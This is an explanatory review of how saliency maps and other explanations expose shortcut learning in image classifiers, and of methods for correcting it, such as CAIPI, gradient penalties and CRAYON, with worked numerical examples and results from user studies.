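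The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, a control they needed because any pasted patch might disturb a model. They also found that some differences in how patients were positioned were similar in the American and Spanish data, so a model that used them could do well in a new hospital, and testing on outside data would miss the shortcut.

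Problems with hospital data had appeared earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well pneumonia models work at other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers, which worked because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others.

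These audits show that experts can use explanations to find a real shortcut. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because a reviewer who looks at the maps and misses the shortcut has no finding to publish.

### Clustering many maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups before anyone looks at them:

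1. The program computes an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It links maps that resemble each other and splits the resulting network where the links are weakest, a technique called spectral clustering.
4. It uses the eigenvalues of the network, a list of numbers that describe its structure, to estimate how many groups there are. If the maps fell into four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. In practice, the program looks for a large jump from one eigenvalue to the next, called an eigengap.

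The reviewer then inspects the groups instead of thousands of individual maps. For the Fisher vector model's horse images, SpRAy found four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The tag probably produced two groups because it sits in a different place in each format. SpRAy compares where the maps are bright, not what the image shows there, so a cue that moved around the image might not form a group.

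The strongest evidence for SpRAy comes from images of aeroplanes. The neural network needed square images, so the program padded the borders of the photographs. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. After SpRAy pointed them to the padding, they changed how the program added it, and the network's output changed a lot.

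Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe group imbalance when they used it to find the few images in which a shortcut and the label do not go together. Many correction methods need such images. A newer, related method uses words instead of groups of maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and have audio-language models caption them. A language model then lists the recurring concepts. People still have to read the list and decide which concepts don't belong.

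### Do other people notice?

The reviewers in these audits knew the methods well, and some had invented them. In two older studies, other people saw explanations of models with known defects.

In the first, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives median ratings for three attribution methods, all of which use gradients:

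| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues had checked separately that attributions can expose a background shortcut. They trained a model on pictures of birds against skies and dogs against bamboo, and it could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. Its saliency maps clearly emphasised the background.

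For each attribution method, most testers who rated the shortcut model said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Testers more firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, a model whose top layer had been reset to random values, and a model shown images of unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

Checking predictions makes sense when they are wrong, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut that produces correct labels. The study can't show how much the maps helped, because every participant saw them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people are familiar with dogs, and might rely less on predictions in a field they know nothing about.

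### When nobody mentions the tag

The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examines what happens when the reviewer does not know which shortcut to look for. As the shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

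To confirm that a model used the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, the model counted as defective. For normal models, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every cue.

For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the defective model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. But maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when the tag was in the picture. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the normal model for a defective one. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

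A reviewer who does not suspect a tag may also look only at images without one. The two models' maps differed somewhat on such images, but a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, and a reviewer with a single model has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. Differences between models' explanations are useful in practice only if a person would notice them.

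Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. One group saw attributions. Another saw concept scores, which measure how much a concept that somebody has named in advance affects a class, and a third saw the most influential training images. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

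| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. Without a warning, attributions and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which means people were undecided. Influential training images didn't help people tell the good model from the defective one.

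The rating scale may understate what people noticed, because whether they would recommend a model depends on their standards as well as on whether they spotted a problem. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Salient features and informative ones

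The false alarms in 2022 raised the possibility that attributions highlight a tag because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this directly. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained neural networks in three settings:

- In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a shortcut.
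- In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of the images of each animal and carried no information about the label.
- In the third setting, no training image had a watermark.

The confounded models used the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced models scored 0.89 on both.

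Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including LRP configured as in the horse audit, to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and, in all three settings, about 2 with it.

The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a model had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2–3%. Models trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more importance than the other models did. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which uses no information from any model.

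Another version of the experiment used the same pictures but stored dark pixels, instead of bright ones, as high numbers. The models learned about as well as before. But with two of the methods, the watermark now reduced the importance of its area in every setting. With a third, it did so in two settings, and with the other two methods it still increased the importance. Some of these maps evidently depended on how the programmer had coded brightness.

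The lightness experiment used 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. To create the confound, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. Models trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. Four of the five explanation methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not the model had learned to use lightness. For the confounded models, darkness was as much of a clue as brightness, so a reviewer could have overlooked half of the shortcut. The fifth method, Deconvolution, would serve a reviewer better because it gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images, and only when lightness was a shortcut.

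The results weaken the first step of the horse audit. Suppose a reviewer thinks that one model in ten relies on a watermark. If maps highlight the watermark in 95% of the models that rely on it and 10% of those that don't, a highlight should raise the reviewer's estimate that a model relies on it from 10% to 51%. If the second figure is 90% instead, the estimate should rise only to 10.5%. These percentages are invented, but the experimental results are much closer to the second case. Looking at more maps does not help, because they share the same bias. Clustering the maps would not remove that bias, and might produce a "watermark" group for a model that ignores watermarks.

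The horse and COVID-19 findings still hold because the researchers changed the images and checked the effect on the predictions. In the horse audit, the neural network's maps did not focus on the tag, unlike the other classifier's. The tag's salience alone would not explain this difference, but the two classifiers were of very different kinds.

Some of the importance the maps gave to the watermark may also have been warranted. Models trained without the watermark did slightly worse when it appeared in test images. Their AUROC was 0.87 instead of 0.90 when half of the images had it, so it had some effect on their output. But a reviewer wants to know whether the model has learned to associate the watermark with dogs, and the maps barely reflected that. Clark and colleagues tested one kind of neural network with default settings for each method, and they concede that what the models had learned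 had a small effect on the maps. Other combinations might do better, but a reviewer would need a way to know which ones.

### Testing by queries alone

A reviewer might not need a saliency map if changing the input and watching the output is enough to show what the model has learned. Sixt and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with 240 people. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and body shape partly predictive as well. Participants had to say which attributes mattered to the model. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to each animal. This group did better than people who saw concept-based explanations and about as well as people who saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step until the model changes its answer. Counterfactuals helped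 people identify some attributes more accurately, however, and participants in an earlier study of 50 people had struggled to find both biases with the grid.

A language model can make many more comparisons than a person looking at a grid. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave this job to GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Using records from a large stroke trial, they trained eight models to predict death or dependency from 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. They then made three defective copies of each, adding one flaw per copy to the log-odds (the sum s in the income example):

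- An underestimated subgroup: the model's log-odds were 1 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- A reversed risk factor: something known to worsen the outlook, such as drowsiness, now improved it.
- An implausible step: the risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were defective. It could write code that sent made-up patients to a model and returned the predictions, but could not see the model's internals. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

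It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of defective models. All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was the smallest of those reversed, at 0.29 in log-odds, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

The audits also produced many false or trivial complaints. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities that were too small to count or affected only some patients, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the program could not find the first problem listed.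 A person who received such a list would therefore still have to test its first item before believing it.

This is a far better detection rate than people achieved with saliency maps, but the tasks were very different. The flaws were large, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those kinds of problem found all 24 flaws without a language model. They did not test whether people could find the same flaws using attributions. The inputs also had names, so an auditor could check them one by one. A photograph has no such list, so somebody has to think of the copyright tag before they can test its effect by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari.

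The audit used explanations too. GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that imitated each model, and these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds on average. They had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. But a program can check such a formula against the model's predictions, which it can't do with a saliency map.

### What the reviewer needs

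Reviewers can detect a shortcut from an explanation only if the explanation's format can show the shortcut, the explanation is faithful to the model, and they know enough about the domain to recognise the cue as irrelevant.

A saliency map shows where in an image the model found its evidence, so it can reveal that a model relies on a tag in a corner. It is much less useful for separating colour from shape, which occupy the same pixels, or for identifying a blur that covers the whole background. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), people judged whether saliency maps matched the objects in photographs, and their answers changed depending on whether the maps were drawn as plain masks, contour lines or heat maps. They also accepted maps that covered too large an area more readily than maps that covered too small an area. People looking for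 shortcuts may therefore accept a map that covers both a dog and the grass behind it as a map of the dog, and miss the model's use of the grass.

Even a clear map may reflect little of what the model has learned. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. Some attribution methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. A reviewer can't detect this by looking at the maps, because they still look sensible.

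Recognizing from an explanation that a model has learned the wrong thing can take domain knowledge. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 classifier whose explanation map highlighted the letter "R" on an X-ray. Anyone can see the letter, but it takes some knowledge of radiology to know that it marks the patient's right side, and more to guess why it might be associated with the disease. One suggestion is that COVID-19 patients often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector.

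Knowing the subject is still not enough to tell whether a model has learned the wrong thing if the task is unclear. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a model that separates land birds from water birds using the background. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their features, but it is the right evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat.

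A cue can also be irrelevant to the label and still have a proper use. Clark and colleagues note that when a watermark covers part of an animal, a good model may need to take the watermark into account to cancel it out. A faithful explanation could then highlight the watermark, and the reviewer could be right that watermarks have nothing to do with dogs, but telling the model to ignore the watermark might make its predictions worse.

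## How does correcting an explanation change the model?

An annotator who finds that a model relies on a shortcut still needs a way to correct the model. Several later papers on this problem use a test case from *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). It adds a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the patch reveals the digit. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 7 has a patch of shade 80. In the test images, the shades are random. A small neural network trained on ordinary digits classified 96% of ordinary test images correctly. The same network trained on digits with patches classified 99.6% of its training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images with random shades.

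A saliency map of this network can reveal the patch, and the annotator can mark it as irrelevant. A program can use this mark to correct the model by changing its weights directly, by adding training images in which the patch no longer matches the digit, or by changing the quantity that training minimises.

### Changing a weight by hand

EluciDebug, the email sorter from 2015, lets users change the weights, with words in the role of the patch. To classify a message, its naive Bayes classifier looks up how probable each word is in each folder, multiplies these probabilities together with the folder's share of all messages, and picks the folder with the larger product. It estimates the probability of a word w in a folder c like this:

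Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Programmers normally set p to 1 so that a word that has never occurred in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Kulesza and colleagues used p to store users' corrections. When a user drags up a word's bar for a folder, the program raises p for that word in that folder.

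Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 100 times in total in the hockey messages and 100 times in the baseball messages. "Goalie" occurs twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. With p at 1, its probability is 3/110 for hockey and 1/110 for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message triples the odds that the message is about hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar up until p is 8, the hockey probability rises to 10/117, and each "goalie" multiplies the odds by about 9.4.

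A fixed p would have less influence as the user labelled more messages and F grew, so the program recalculates p to keep it in proportion to F. Kulesza and colleagues made this a design principle because people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect. They also let users undo any number of edits, because a correction can make the predictions worse. Small arrows show which predictions became more or less confident after each edit.

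### Did the edits help?

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible at separating messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It started with five labelled messages of each kind and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that showed no explanations and accepted only labels. The table gives the averages:

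| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 61 | not possible |
| F1 score of the participant's classifier | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when the classifier uses all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug's users built better classifiers than people who could only give labels, using about a quarter as many labels, and they did not report a higher workload. But the labels-only classifier used ten words, which the program selected again after every label. EluciDebug's classifiers also started with ten words but had about 36 on average by the end.

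Kulesza and colleagues later recomputed the scores with classifiers that used every word in the labelled messages and ignored the users' edits to individual words. This reversed the result, because the labels-only group had labelled almost four times as many messages. The EluciDebug group's score was 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 its users had reached with their edits. In this task, then, 61 corrections achieved no more than using every word would have.

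A list of every word would have been much harder to inspect, though, and EluciDebug is meant to let people see what they are correcting. Its users did at least as well as the other group after the same number of actions, with either set of words. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that editing is most useful when labels are scarce or expensive. They also warn that the editing tools may have distracted people from labelling. Three of EluciDebug's users labelled no messages.

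The users scored 14.1 out of 16 on questions about which words mattered, but only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, even though the explanation displayed it. A user who overlooks folder size may try to fix a mistake by reweighting words that did not cause it.

Direct editing does not carry over well to the digit classifier. Ross and colleagues' network has 50 units in its first layer, so the 16 pixels of a patch connect to that layer through 800 weights, and the four corners together through 3,200. Setting all 3,200 to zero would remove the patch's influence, but the network could no longer detect pen strokes in the corners. It also would not work if the patch could appear anywhere in the image.

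People can also change a complex model's answers without retraining it. Teso and colleagues describe a system that explains a model's predictions with rules, lets the user edit a rule, and stores the edit in a layer on top of the model. For each new case, the system checks whether the edited rule changes the model's answer. The results get worse once the edited rules differ too much from what the model has learned.

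### Adding images in which the patch means nothing

In CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, the annotator's corrections change the training data, and the training procedure updates the weights. The annotator sees an image, its predicted label and a LIME explanation. If the label and explanation are both right, the annotator changes nothing, and if the label is wrong, the annotator supplies the right one. If the label is right for the wrong reasons, the annotator marks the parts of the image that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

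LIME gives each part j of the image a coefficient wⱼ, and the annotator's marks form the set

C = { j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the annotator considers part j irrelevant }

For each part in C, the program makes c copies of the image. It alters that part in every copy but keeps the label and the rest of the image. It then adds the original and all c · |C| copies to the training set and refits the model.

If the image is a 7 with a patch of shade 80 and c is 3, the program might add three copies of the same 7 with patches of shade 12, 143 and 230. The shade no longer predicts the digit in these images, but the pen strokes still do. Teso and Kersting suggest that the program could fill the marked part with random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another training image from the same class. The last option would work less well here because about a quarter of the other 7s have their patch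 in the same corner, also with a shade of 80. Swapping in that corner from one of them would leave the patch unchanged, while swapping it in from any other 7 would remove the patch.

A linear classifier shows why the copies work. Suppose its score for "7" is

s = w₁ · strokes + w₂ · patch + b

and training requires every 7 to score at least 1. If two copies with patches of shade 12 and 230 both score exactly 1, subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂ · (230 − 12) = 0, so w₂ must be zero. Copies that score more than 1 do not impose such an equation, so in practice they only push w₂ towards zero. The argument does not cover neural networks.

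Teso and Kersting therefore tested a neural network in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and added patches as Ross and colleagues had done with the digits:

| Correction | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| 1 copy per image | 94% | 82% |
| 3 copies per image | 92% | 85% |
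| 5 copies per image | 92% | 86% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 90% | 85% |

The first copy brought most of the improvement. Accuracy on the training images fell because the network could no longer get the answer from the patch, so an annotator who watched only training accuracy would have thought the corrections were making the model worse.

In this experiment, a program that knew where the patches were, rather than an annotator, corrected every training image without mistakes or omissions. The result shows that the mechanism works with perfect corrections, but not how many corrections a person would have to make.

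The effect of a correction also depends on the type of model. In another experiment, Teso and Kersting used images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels that could be classified by either of two rules. In every positive image, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In every negative image, neither was true. An annotator cannot indicate the intended rule through labels alone, but can rule out the other by marking its pixels as irrelevant. These corrections steered a classifier designed to use few features towards the intended rule. They had little effect on a classifier that spreads its weight over many features, because it could go on using both rules.

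CAIPI also has practical drawbacks. Adding five copies of every image makes the training set six times as large, and somebody has to decide how to alter the marked part. Random grey is a natural replacement for a grey patch, but the right replacement for the lake behind a duck is less obvious.

### Penalising the model for using the patch

Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change what training minimises. For one image, their loss is

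−log p(correct label) + λ · Σⱼ ( Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ )²

The first term is the usual prediction error, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. In the second term, Aⱼ is 1 if the annotator marked pixel j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the model's probability for label k. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities change when pixel j becomes slightly brighter. Training therefore has to find weights that predict the labels well while keeping the log-probabilities from being very sensitive to the marked pixels. The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes this sensitivity. The full loss sums these terms over all images and includes a common third term that keeps the weights small.

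With two labels and a simple model, one can work out the penalty by hand. Suppose the model has to tell 7s from 3s, p is its probability for "7", and the log-odds rise by w for each unit of brightness in the patch. The derivative of log p is then (1 − p)w, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw. Their sum is

(1 − 2p)w

If p is 0.88 and w is 2, this comes to −0.76 × 2 = −1.52, and its square is about 2.31.

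Suppose two models both give this image a probability of 0.88 for the correct label, but one relies on the patch with a weight of 2, while the other gives the patch no weight and relies on the pen strokes. Their prediction error is the same, −log 0.88 or about 0.13, so training on the labels alone would not favor either. With λ at 1, the penalty raises the first model's loss to 2.44 and leaves the second model's at 0.13.

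The penalty also depends on how confident the model is. With w still at 2, it changes as follows:

| Probability p | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 0.88 | 2.31 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 |

The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however much the model relies on the patch, because brightening the patch raises one log-probability by as much as it lowers the other. This is a problem with uncertainty sampling, which sends the annotator the images closest to 0.5. Marks on those images have almost no effect until training makes the model more confident about them.

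Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient of log-probabilities, which worked better in their tests than the alternatives, including the gradient of the probability. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, which is close to zero when the model is confident. At p = 0.99, the squared value would be only 0.0004, so a model that was sure of its answer because of the patch would be penalised very little for using it.

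Programmers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out images have the same patches as the training images, this method will favour a model that uses the patch. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the prediction error and the penalty are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference, but when it was much larger, the penalty outweighed the labels and the model did about as well as random guessing.

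With the patches marked in the training images, the digit network recovered the accuracy it had on ordinary digits. The number of marks a person would need to make is less clear. On a toy dataset like the one with the two colour rules, the network switched rules after about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch had to include some of them.

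The method needs fast explanations because training recomputes them constantly. On the digits, computing a gradient took 0.000045 seconds and computing a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds. But gradients have drawbacks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that attribution methods can give opposite scores for two inputs that look identical, which makes them unreliable to train on. A smaller gradient also does not guarantee that the model has stopped using the shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that the effect on behaviour varies strongly between training methods.

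Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without any annotations. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty for relying on them. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although nobody had pointed out the patch. After several rounds, an expert can compare the resulting models and choose the one with the most sensible reasons, instead of marking images. However, the expert has to stop at the right round, because later networks sometimes relied on the patch again.

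### Comparing the methods on the same images

Teso and Kersting's result suggests that copies and penalties work about equally well. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested six methods side by side, including a method called HINT that rewards the model for using a region the annotator has marked as relevant. The table gives the accuracy on test images for three of them:

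| Method | Digits with patches | Clothing with patches | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Added copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Training without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |

On images with artificial patches, the copies and the penalty brought accuracy back to about what it would have been without patches. The reward did not help the clothing classifier. Friedrich and colleagues note that rewarding a model for using the right region does not necessarily stop it from also using the wrong one. People also tend to find it easier to mark the wrong evidence, because they often know that something is irrelevant without being able to say exactly what the model should use instead.

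None of the six methods raised accuracy on the skin images, the only real scientific data in the comparison. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every test. Research on the approach continues, for example in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026).

### The sugar beet study

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to a shortcut that nobody had introduced on purpose. They wanted a neural network to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and took 2,410 images with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the three in an ordinary colour photograph.

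The network was 99% accurate, averaged over healthy and infected leaves. This was suspicious, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers drew saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on the network's last convolutional layer, and clustered them much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. The maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones, even when the infected leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

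A plant biologist decided from the predictions and maps that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers used this one judgement to make a mask for every image, with 0 for leaf and 1 for everything else. They retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty that uses the gradients behind the Grad-CAM maps. Afterwards, the maps for infected leaves highlighted the spots.

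Schramowski and colleagues had no images free of the shortcut to test the new network on, so they painted over the background of the test images in two ways:

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average value | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 4 points on unchanged images but raised it by 6 or 32 points on altered images, depending on the replacement background. In the last row, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, but this may be partly because the backgrounds looked unlike anything it had seen in training. The first replacement stays closer to a real background, so the 6-point gain is probably the safer estimate.

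The correction did not work for a second network, which used only ordinary colour images. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network kept using the background. They explain that the evidence the hyperspectral network used on the leaf was mostly at wavelengths outside the visible range. Colour images lack those wavelengths, and correction can remove a shortcut only if the data contain something else the model can learn from.

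The researchers also chose λ by checking whether the resulting maps looked right. This is understandable, since using the shortcut raised accuracy on their own data. But it means the improved maps are not independent evidence of success, so accuracy on altered images is better evidence.

They also used the penalty on the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The corrected network's maps no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy on a set of five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Some of that loss presumably came from ignoring a cue that was still present in the test images.

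### Will annotators object to a right answer?

CAIPI and the beet correction both depend on someone objecting to an explanation even when the prediction is right. Schramowski and colleagues surveyed 106 people online to test whether people care about the explanation in such cases. The participants learned that an image of 3 × 3 black and white pixels was positive if both top corners were white. They then watched a simulated model classify 30 images as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%.

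All three groups saw the same predictions. One group saw no explanations. Another saw the two most important pixels marked, and from the sixth image on, these were the correct corners. The third group also saw two pixels marked, but from the twelfth image on, these were always the wrong pair, the top right corner and the pixel to its left. Trust that the model had learned the correct rule rose significantly in the first two groups but not in the third, where people still had doubts even when every prediction was right. An earlier questionnaire by Teso and Kersting had a similar result. Of 17 students, 35% believed that a model had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 65% when the explanations became correct, and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong.

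These participants knew the exact rule and had only nine pixels to check, whereas a biologist examining a hyperspectral image has no such rule. Schramowski and colleagues point out that early in an infection, even an expert cannot be sure what a valid explanation would look like. The survey also measured only trust, and participants did not have to correct any explanations.

### Asking only for a yes or a no

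Outlining a region in thousands of images takes a lot of work. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) reduced the task to one question per image in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. They tested their method, CRAYON, on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water and most landbirds appear in front of land. Crowd workers saw each photograph with the model's saliency map and answered whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. Two people judged each map, and the program dropped the map if they disagreed. Across three datasets, 5,893 people took part, and few correction methods have been tested with real annotators on such a large scale.

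Let M be the saliency map of the original model and M′ the map of the model during retraining, both scaled so that the highest value is 1. For every map that got a "yes", training adds the penalty

Σ M′ · (1 − M)

and for every map that got a "no", it adds

Σ M′ · M

where the sums run over all points of the map. After a "yes", the model pays for highlighting anything that the approved map did not. After a "no", it pays for highlighting the same places again. Suppose an image has only two regions, and the original map gives 0.2 to the bird and 1 to the water. The workers say "no". If the new map is the same as the old one, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.04. If the new map gives 1 to the bird and 0.2 to the water, it is 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The usual prediction error remains in the loss.

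Lee and colleagues measured accuracy in the group of images on which each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

| Training | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| Original model | 28% |
| Gradient penalty with exact outlines | 54% |
| "No" answers only | 47% |
| "Yes" answers only | 67% |
| "Yes" and "no" answers | 72% |

One-word answers did better than exact outlines, which is surprising because outlines carry more information. Lee and colleagues suspect that outlines are a poor target because they contain only zeros and ones, while saliency maps contain every value in between. The gap was even larger on a dataset of faces in which hair colour was a shortcut for smiling, at 83% against 42%.

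Accuracy in the worst group reached about 70% with answers for only 500 of the 4,795 training images. Applying the same answers to a different type of neural network raised its accuracy in the worst group from 66% to 77%.

Most of the improvement came from the "yes" answers, which limits how well the method can correct a very strong shortcut. Workers can approve a map only if the model sometimes uses the right evidence. If the digit network relied on the patch in every image, all the answers would be "no", and training would push the network away from the patch without any approved maps to guide it. The method also depends on the saliency maps being accurate, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed how misleading they can be.

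### What each method asks for

| Method | From the annotator | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing weights (EluciDebug) | A new weight for a named feature | Features that people recognise, and few enough to display |
| Adding copies (CAIPI) | A mark on the irrelevant part | Nothing special, but it has to be retrained on more data |
| Gradient penalty | A mask of irrelevant pixels | Outputs that change smoothly with the input, as in neural networks |
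| Yes-or-no answers (CRAYON) | One answer per saliency map | A trained image network that can produce saliency maps |

The methods also differ in how many examples one correction affects. In EluciDebug, raising the weight of "goalie" affects every message that contains the word. A mark on one image applies only to that image, and the model may not generalise from it. The biologist's correction applied to all 2,410 leaf images only because the leaf could serve as the mask in each one.

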